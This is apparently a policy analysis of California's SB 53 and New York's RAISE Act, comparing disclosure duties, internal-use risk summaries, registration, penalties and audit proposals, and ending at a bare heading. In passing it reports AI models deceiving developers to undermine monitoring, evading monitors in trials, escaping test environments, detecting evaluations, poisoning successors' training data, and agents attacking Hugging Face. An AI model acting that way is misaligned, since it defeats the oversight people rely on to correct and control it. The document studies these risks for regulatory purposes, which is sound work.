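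Most kinds of incident count only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophic risk has led to harm. Theft of an unreleased model's weights, for example, would not count unless it led to death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its own developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts even if no harm results, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

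### Penalties

Only large frontier developers face civil penalties under the Act. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework. A smaller frontier developer that releases a model without a transparency report also breaks the law, but the Act sets no penalty for this.

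A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. If a court treated each missing quarterly summary as one violation, a company that ignored the duty for a whole year would owe at most $4 million. The trade groups that opposed the bill considered $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty, but the Legislature did not grant this.

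A missing summary is also hard to detect. Cal OES can notice when a company that usually files misses its date. But when a company has never filed, the office cannot tell whether it is hiding an assessment or has never made one. An employee is the most likely source of that information. The Act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that their employer has violated the Act. An earlier version also protected contractors.

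### How public assessments became confidential summaries

SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and to plan a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025. Senator Wiener added the transparency duties in July, after the governor's working group published its final report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

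The July version of the bill would have required large developers to publish on their websites their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its analysis that month that the most serious risks might emerge well before release, and that publication would help decision-makers, experts and the public prepare. Wiener then agreed to amendments that went further. One would have required a developer to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached one of the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities or catastrophic risk. Because the trigger was what the model could do, a company could have had to give notice long before releasing the model, or even if it never released it.

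The bill's final rewrite came late. An earlier floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), shows that on 2 September the bill still directed incident reports to the Attorney General. By 5 September it directed them to Cal OES and had replaced the internal-use assessments with confidential summaries.

| Subject | Bill with the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
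| Risk assessments of internal use | Developer publishes the assessments | Developer sends Cal OES confidential summaries |
| Schedule for these | A number of days, stated in a public document | Every three months, or another schedule given to Cal OES |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold | Report to the Attorney General within 15 days | No separate report |
| Theft of model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm follows |
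| Risk information at release | Results, the reasoning behind them, and the access and independence of outside testers | Summaries of assessments and results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in September that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee repeated its July argument that the worst risks may come before release, but it no longer claimed that the disclosures would help the public prepare for those risks. It now expected the bill to give "some insight and scrutiny" into development from training onwards, rather than the "insight and scrutiny" it had expected in July.

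The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected even to the confidential version. They called quarterly filing unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. In objecting to the frequency, they overlooked the developer's right to propose another schedule. The security worry is more serious, since a state office would hold several companies' assessments of their own worst risks in one place. But the developer writes the summary and can leave out the technical details that an attacker would want. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that SB 53 would mostly formalise what it and other leading companies already did.

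The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the rewritten bill 45–7 on 12 September. The bill had been public for about a week, and the committee had noted the day before the vote that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

### What outsiders learn before a release

Suppose a large frontier developer trains a model from October to January, gives it to its engineers in February and releases it in September.

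Until September, the public can read the company's framework, which describes its general approach to risk and to securing unreleased weights. SB 53 does not require the company to publish any document about this particular model until release day, when its transparency report is due.

Cal OES may receive some information earlier. If the company files quarterly and assesses the risks of internal use in February, a summary should arrive by the end of March, about five months before the release. The office might learn that the company considered whether the model could evade its controls, and what the company concluded. If the company made no assessment, or chose a yearly schedule, Cal OES might receive nothing before September.

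SB 53 does not require the company to tell any outsider before release that the training run took place, how much compute it used, what the full test results were or when it plans to release the model. If the same company planned to sell the model in Europe, the Commission should have received an EU notice by about October with the company's compute estimate but no risk assessment. California might receive a summary of the risks without the compute figure, and SB 53 does not expressly authorise Cal OES to pass that summary to the Commission or any other government.

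## New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of California's SB 53, often word for word. Its main addition is a duty to register. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a disclosure statement on file with the state. The statement describes the company and its owners but does not have to mention any model.

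### Two versions of the Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which became law in March 2026, made the amendments. It repealed all of Article 44-B of the General Business Law, which contained the December text, and replaced it with a new article.

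Many online descriptions still cover the December version. JD Supra, a legal news site, gives maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amended Act sets them at $1 million and $3 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* has errors that are harder to spot, because it is meant to describe the amended law and gets the $500 million revenue test right. It wrongly includes a $100 million minimum for computing costs, a rule for models trained on the output of larger ones, and a definition of "critical harm" that starts at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amended article contains none of these.

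The old version of the Act is easiest to recognise by its main document, the "safety and security protocol", which the amended Act replaces with a frontier AI framework like California's. A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* thinks the protocol and the framework are similar in many ways, but that the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and reducing risk. The amendments also deleted a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

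Section numbers can mislead too, because their contents differ between versions of the Act. In Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), a page in a free legal database, section 1424 sets the Act's geographical scope and takes effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed the original. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) reproduces the current text, in which the section covers how the Act relates to other laws and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

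### What New York copied and what it changed

The amended Act defines a frontier model, a large frontier developer, deployment and catastrophic risk as California does. It also requires the same transparency report, including the four summaries that large developers must add, by the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. One system card can therefore meet both states' reporting requirements.

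In the bill's opening findings, the legislature said that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that it wanted to make these documents compulsory because not all of the developers were providing information that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

The differences are mostly in how much control the state has over the filings and how quickly it gets them.

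| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state agrees to |
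| Registration | None | Large developers must keep a disclosure statement on file |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Employees who report violations | Protection for staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents | No protection in the Act itself |

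*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the New York and California frameworks identical. Both cover the same ten subjects, but New York's requirement to describe them "in detail" could matter in court. If a company's framework covered internal use with only one sentence, promising to assess its models when it considers an assessment appropriate, New York's Attorney General could argue that the description is not detailed. The Act allows penalties when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant" document.

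However, New York's stricter wording applies only to how a company describes its process. Like California, New York sets no minimum frequency or level of thoroughness for assessments, so a company could describe in detail a process under which it rarely assesses anything. The wording may still affect what Californians can read, since a company that must publish a detailed framework for New York has little reason to write a vaguer one for California.

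The Act also applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Most released models will qualify because New Yorkers can use them, but a model might not qualify before its release. For example, if a company trains a model in Texas and only its staff in California use it, the company has a good argument that the Act does not yet apply. That argument fails if engineers in a Manhattan office also use the model. The Act exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, the state's public-private computing consortium.

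### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York copied this duty from SB 53 and kept its weaknesses. For example, neither law defines internal use or specifies what a summary must contain.

New York is stricter than California about the filing schedule. A company can replace California's quarterly schedule without Cal OES's approval, but in New York it must keep filing every three months until the state agrees to a different schedule. This gives New York officials some leverage. For example, they could agree to two filings a year if the company promises an extra summary whenever its staff start using a new model.

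The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), administers the Act. According to National Law Review's compliance guide *New York RAISE Act*, current DFS guidance asks companies to file summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, unless they have agreed another schedule with DIGIT. The first full quarter under the Act ends on 31 March 2027, so summaries for that quarter are due by the end of April.

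A common deadline and registration both make a missing summary easier to notice. Cal OES has no list of the companies that might owe it a summary, but DIGIT will have one. The list will come with the names of three contacts at each company, so DIGIT will know whom to ask if a company sends no summary. An employee who reveals that the company's answer was false would have to rely on other laws for protection.

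A company that repeatedly fails to submit quarterly summaries also faces larger penalties in New York than in California. If a court treated each of four missing summaries as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 million in New York and $4 million in California.

DIGIT can pass the summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General where appropriate. SB 53 does not expressly give Cal OES the power to share summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already have. The Act exempts the summaries from the state's public-records law, so the public will not see them.

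DIGIT may learn something about an unreleased model from a summary, provided that the model has a connection to New York and the company has assessed the risks of using it internally. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* misses this when it describes unreleased models as a gap that the Act will not close. The description is accurate for the public and outside researchers, since the transparency report is due only at release.

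### The disclosure statement

California has nothing like section 1428 of the New York law, which makes it unlawful for a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified text of the section, lists what the statement must identify:

- the company and every name under which it does business
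- its principal place of business and each of its offices in New York
- its major owners
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer questions about the Act from DIGIT and other government bodies.

If a developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. Few listed companies have a shareholder that large, so many of their lists will be empty. The rule will be more informative about private laboratories, whose investors the public may not otherwise be able to identify.

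None of these items concerns a particular model, so the company does not have to name its models, give their training compute, describe its tests or say when it plans a release. For example, if a company files in December 2026 and its names, offices, owners and contacts stay the same, it does not have to file another statement until December 2028, even if it trains three frontier models in that time and releases two. The state would learn about the two released models from their transparency reports. It might learn about the third from an internal-use summary, but it might not learn about it at all.

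The statement comes closest to a notice about a model when a company whose group already passes the revenue test starts training its first frontier model. The company immediately becomes a large frontier developer and needs a statement on file to continue the work in New York, so DIGIT would learn early that a new developer existed. The company would not have to file anything when it began training its second model.

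A company must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if the information in it changes materially or if ownership of "the frontier model" passes to someone else. The last condition is odd because the company never had to identify a model.

DIGIT may be able to require more in the statement than the four listed subjects, because the section also requires the company to provide "all the information required by the office", in a form that the office prescribes. If DIGIT used that form to require a list of the company's frontier models, a new model could count as a material change and trigger a renewal. The registration would then work much like a notice for each model. A company could object that the legislature meant the four subjects to be the full list, but that reading would not easily explain the quoted words.

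Large frontier developers also pay the cost of administering the Act, which DFS divides among them in "pro rata shares". A company that has not paid its share may not operate a frontier model in New York, even if it has filed. The section does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. Because few companies train models this large, each one's bill could depend heavily on how many others register.

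DIGIT itself can impose the penalty for not registering, after notice and a hearing. The penalty is $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A full year without a statement would cost $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

The Attorney General might be able to seek the larger penalties of up to $1 million and $3 million, which apply when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a document that the Act requires. A disclosure statement seems to be such a document. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) presents these fines as the penalty for failing to register, which is correct only if courts accept that reading. State officials have not settled the matter. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act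 against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

DIGIT cannot use registration to block a model, because section 1428 sets no safety test for models and gives DIGIT no power to reject a complete statement because of what a model can do. DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contact details. If a well-known laboratory is missing, journalists and rivals can ask why. But the list will not show how many frontier models a company has or whether it is about to release another.

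### DIGIT's first months

In a July 2026 announcement carried by EIN Presswire, *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, Hochul's office described DIGIT as a central body for digital safety in general that would start with the largest frontier developers. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported DIGIT's first full-time appointment in September, a little over three months before the Act was due to take effect.

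DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and told large developers to register by 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

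The deadline is awkward for companies near the revenue threshold. Whether a company counts as large depends on its revenue in the preceding calendar year, so its status on 1 January 2027 depends on its 2026 revenue. The section contains no grace period, so a company whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2026 needs a statement on file the day after that year ends, probably before its 2026 accounts are final.

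On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a state research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems. Engadget reports that more than 80 New York scientists will contribute, using Empire AI's computers. The centre will also help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers. The Act requires companies to publish their frameworks but not to send them to DIGIT, though DIGIT may be able to require this by regulation.

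Section 1429 allows DIGIT to make rules to implement the Act. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would help safety and transparency, such as reporting information after a critical safety incident or sending frameworks to DIGIT. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, so New York's office appears to have more freedom to respond if filings contain too little information.

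It is uncertain how much more DIGIT can require under section 1429. It could rely on the section to require a short notice before every release, since that would be an additional reporting requirement. A developer could reply that permission to "consider" a requirement is not permission to impose one, and that the legislature had already decided which documents were due at release. DIGIT has the stronger argument, because the provision would achieve little if the office could only think about new requirements. But the provision's examples are modest, and a court might be less willing to accept a rule that went far beyond them.

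The power also covers only information. Spangler reported that Hochul had raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Such a rule would govern how companies build or control their models, so it would probably need a new law.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes the Illinois law's requirements as similar to those of California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents. SB 315 also requires independent audits of safety compliance, a requirement that California's legislature removed from SB 53 before passing it. An outside auditor could check whether a company follows its framework, which officials in California and New York cannot easily learn from the company's own summaries.

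## The view that disclosure should come first and binding limits later

California and New York each dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and kept the duty to disclose. Politics explains much of this. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as what the state's political process would accept. Some people whose advice shaped the law also defend disclosure on principle. They think a government should first make companies reveal what they know about their models, and set binding limits once it knows enough to choose good ones.

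Bommasani and colleagues made this case in 2025, in a report that Governor Newsom requested. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, developed it into a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the guide in November 2026. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the report and the guide, and several other people contributed to both, so the guide is not an independent endorsement of the earlier report. Some contributors have since joined organisations that file or receive the documents in question. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at Cal OES.

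### The evidence dilemma

Bommasani and colleagues take the term "evidence dilemma" from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI changes so fast that lawmakers often have to decide before they have much evidence. Rules made early may be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave the public unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities, and by then it may be too late to reduce the risk. Singer and colleagues add that governments may get stuck with bad early rules.

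The training-compute threshold in SB 1047 shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. Bommasani and colleagues note that within months of Newsom's veto, developers were making much of their progress through inference scaling, which means using more compute each time a model runs. SB 53 uses the same kind of threshold, but if it covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer only has to write some extra documents. Under SB 1047, the same mistake could have forced the developer to build shutdown controls and pay for audits. Disclosure has no such advantage when the threshold misses a dangerous model, because the developer doesn't have to disclose anything.

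Bommasani and colleagues use the internet to illustrate the danger of waiting. Its early protocols served a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program he had written to count the machines online. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses years before, but policymakers responded to individual incidents without addressing the underlying design. By the time the internet became a commercial network, the flaws were very hard to remove.

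Supporters of disclosure think lawmakers can act before a disaster happens. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired an advocacy group on technology and democracy, complained that their draft mainly urged California to wait and see, according to Local News Matters' *Newsom's AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models* (2025). His complaint is fair to the report, which endorsed no bill, but less fair to the idea behind it, since companies would have to start disclosing immediately.

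The group's work shows how disclosure can produce evidence. By June 2025 it had concluded that the evidence of risk from biological weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft, and it relied heavily on what developers had published about their models. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The companies released these findings voluntarily and could have stopped at any time. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish at least summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.

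However, filings can improve later laws only if lawmakers learn what is in them. SB 53's provision on sending reports to the Legislature, which Counsel Stack reproduces, does not mention the internal-use summaries, so Cal OES might never share the evidence most relevant to rules on unreleased models.

### Holding a company to its own account

Disclosure can also constrain a company directly. Once a company has described its practices, it must follow them and may not lie about them, although the state does not tell it which tests to run. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly for this reason. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company welcomed the law's use of disclosure instead of prescriptive technical requirements.

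This approach makes it easier for the state to prove a violation. The Attorney General only has to show that a company broke its own framework. Proving that the company's model is dangerous might take years of argument among experts. The drawback is that cautious lawyers will advise companies to promise less in their frameworks.

Bommasani and colleagues also expect disclosure to affect ordinary lawsuits over harm. A company that publishes its safety practices and lets outsiders check them should have a better defence, while one with suspect practices would be more exposed to liability. These lawsuits would have to be brought under other laws, because SB 53 does not let private parties sue over violations of its disclosure duties, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

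California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face that the company's models had carried out in July. The case will test how far a developer's statements about safety can bind it. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack.

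According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta relies on public nuisance and on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. California could use both against a company that had never filed anything under SB 53. A win would show that a company can be penalized for misleading statements about safety, but it would not show that the state needed a special disclosure law to do so.

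### What "verify" adds to "trust"

Singer and colleagues use "trust" to mean letting companies design their own ways of managing risk, because companies have much of the technical expertise, and requiring them to disclose the evidence behind their choices. They use "verify" to mean that government bodies can check whether the companies are right about the risks and about how well their practices work.

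The history of tobacco explains why Bommasani and colleagues want both. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and the manufacturers' own research confirmed it while they emphasised doubt in public. In 1966 the United States began to require a one-line warning on cigarette packs that smoking might be hazardous, which the manufacturers had lobbied for in place of a stronger one. Litigation eventually revealed their internal evidence and ended in a 1998 settlement, with payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

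Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent bodies must check what an industry says. They draw the same lesson from ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. They do not claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies.

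The tobacco case is also a problem for the disclosure-first view, because disclosure is a good first step only if it doesn't make binding limits harder to adopt later. The warning on cigarette packs was a modest disclosure rule, and weak federal regulation then overrode stronger state efforts. AI companies could likewise point to their filings as proof that the public needs no further protection.

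California already has some ways to check what developers disclose: whistleblower protections, incident reports and the Attorney General's power to sue. These can expose a false filing, but usually only after an insider has reported it or an incident has occurred. Outside evaluation before release remains voluntary, and a large developer can comply with SB 53 by truthfully reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

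California has also begun to regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register from 1 January 2029. An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for what is being audited.

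Neither law requires a developer to get an audit, although having one may reduce its liability if its AI causes harm. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

### The objection that officials verify nothing

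Suppose a company tells Cal OES, in a two-paragraph summary, that it tested whether its new model could evade monitoring and judged the risk to be low. The office cannot demand the full assessment, so it can confirm only that the company sent the summary.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the lack of verification a main objection to the law. It also quotes Newsom's admission that the bill "does a little, not enough". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

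A defender can reply that the summary is useful because it records what the company claimed and when. If the model later evades its monitors, or an employee gives the Attorney General the full assessment, the state can compare the incident or the assessment with what the company reported. Officials can also compare the summary with the company's framework and with other developers' filings. If one developer describes a risk that the others never mention, officials know what to ask the others, though they can refuse to answer.

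Checking companies' claims later is a decent answer to the worry that they will lie, since a company that expects to be checked has a reason to be truthful now. It is much weaker when a company is honestly mistaken. Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests may underestimate the harm a model could do in real use. A company could describe such a test accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion, and comparing documents would not reveal the error. Someone independent would have to examine the model itself, and their tests might have the same flaw. Checking a claim later is also little help if the model has already caused a catastrophe.

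Supporters of disclosure concede that it is not enough. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also thought it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for about a month.

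One practical reason to require disclosure before audits is that auditors need standards to check companies against. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described methods of evaluating AI as "nascent and ad hoc." The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines federal rules that OpenAI had proposed, including audits and comparable transparency reports, and argues that some of the proposed duties depend on earlier steps that the proposal does not spell out.

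In a September order, Newsom asked experts to consider whether companies should have to obtain verification of their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reported. The resulting recommendations, released in November, would require licensed auditors to assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If the Legislature agrees, officials would no longer have to rely on companies' own summaries.

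Those officials would then have to worry about the auditors' independence. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), which quotes him, reports that the experts suggested the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself.

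Even a fully independent auditor can only establish the facts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argues that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools to back them up. If an auditor finds that a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, the government needs either a rule that the company has broken or the power to intervene. A government that puts disclosure first must therefore eventually decide that it has enough evidence to write such rules.

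California began moving from disclosure towards binding limits less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, when its November 2026 recommendations called for baseline safety standards set by the state and independent testing throughout development. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), justified the recommendations by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The theory predicts this shift, but it is unclear whether the disclosure filings contributed much to it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

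## The view that regulators need earlier notice and power to act on it

Critics of disclosure-first laws make two complaints. The first is that a duty tied to release comes too late, because companies use their most capable models for months before releasing them. The second is that officials who receive a notice can do little with it. Bills and policy papers often combine the two into a single case for stronger regulation, but the complaints rest on different facts, and a person can accept either without the other.

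### The months before release

Testing a product before it goes on sale works well when it mainly endangers its buyers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives the examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. But an AI model can do harm from inside the company that built it, before it is released.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, published by Apollo Research in April 2025 (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), argues that regulators need earlier notice and the power to act on it. It starts from the prediction that companies will use the most advanced future systems themselves before anyone else can. Current models are already kept internal for months before the public can use them, including each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Thieves and foreign governments have good reason to want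 such a model during that time.

A model may also be more dangerous when its developer uses it than when a customer does, because it can have more access to the developer's systems. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a company can let an internal model read its private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers. An employee with the right permissions could also misuse the model.

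The most worrying cases involve models that help to build other models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could distort safety research, plant flaws in code or poison the data that trains its successor. The successor's transparency report would appear only at its release, long after the damage was done.

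The evidence that companies use weaker safeguards internally is less complete. Stix and colleagues thought this plausible in 2025 but called it speculative. Kwon and Casper report that developers often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Narayan wrote in September 2026 that companies sometimes run their more advanced internal models with fewer safeguards than their public ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running without the usual blocks on high-risk cyber activity, but that was for a test, so the attack is weak evidence about the tools engineers use every day.

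Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a better example of why timing matters. Instead of releasing the model publicly, Anthropic gave it to dozens of organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53, Anthropic's chief science officer said the model's skill at this did not come from specialised training. If a dangerous ability can emerge from general improvement, a training plan will not show when to expect it. Staff may already be using the model by the time anyone notices. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

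### What an earlier notice could tell officials

SB 53 and the RAISE Act already cover internal use to some extent through their confidential summaries. In California and New York, the argument over extending notification to internal use is therefore now largely about what a filing should contain.

Charnock and colleagues propose a fuller filing, which a company could send to regulators or, in a less detailed form, publish. It would cover four subjects:

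- what the internal models can do, including their scores on tests of AI research and the share of the company's internal computing that goes to running them
- what staff use them for, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- which safeguards the company applies, and whether it has tried to get a model to fool its monitors
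- who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour.

These are mostly facts about how the company works, so an official could compare them from quarter to quarter without trusting a judgement that risk is "low". If a company's models go from working alone for minutes to working alone for days, that justifies a telephone call even if the company's risk assessment has not changed.

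The paper also defines internal use by the task, so the definition covers any model that does work such as AI research, evaluation or maintaining core infrastructure inside the company, even if customers can use the same model. If the definition covered only models that nobody outside the company can use, the company's duty could end on release day, even though its engineers might still be giving the model access to the training process.

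Timing is harder, because internal models change continuously. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February. By March its abilities may be quite different, although the company could honestly have considered each change too small to report. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. This would guarantee regular reports, though the company would still decide which updates were major.

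Companies have reasonable objections to some of this, since a competitor that learned about a large shift of computing towards internal research might speed up its own research. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence and publish only summaries. They accept that regulators may dislike these details, but argue that a developer is still better off finding a problem before it becomes an incident.

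### Why a notice may change nothing

Suppose a company tells Cal OES that its new internal model evaded monitoring in three trials out of a hundred, and that staff will keep using it. Even an official who understands and believes the summary has no power under SB 53 to make the company fix the problem.

ARI emphasised this gap in its November 2025 paper on why SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. It argues that even if a company identifies a substantial catastrophic risk from a system already in use, SB 53 does not require the company to reduce that risk. Verification would not solve this, because the company in the example told the truth.

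ARI wanted a federal law to add three things besides verification. Agencies would set minimum standards, so that a company could not comply by keeping very weak promises. They could also change which models, developers and incidents the law covers, because Congress may take years to update a statute. Finally, federal experts would have legal authority to respond if they learned that a catastrophe was happening or about to happen.

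ARI's paper slightly overstates how little SB 53 demands. It claims that a company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks, but a framework that said so would probably break the law. ARI's main point still holds, because a company can promise little and rewrite its promises later.

The paper praised New York's RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safeguards and forbidding unreasonably risky releases, but the March 2026 amendments removed that ban.

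A notice can be useful even when officials have no power to stop a model's release, if it leads them to do something else they would not otherwise have done. For example, an agency that learns that an unreleased model is very good at breaking into hospital software could hire specialists, ask the legislature for a new law, or urge hospitals to install updates.

California's internal-use summaries come closest to being useless, because Cal OES has no express power to share them. New York's could be of some use even if DIGIT never gains power over models, because DIGIT can share them.

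### Wanting one without the other

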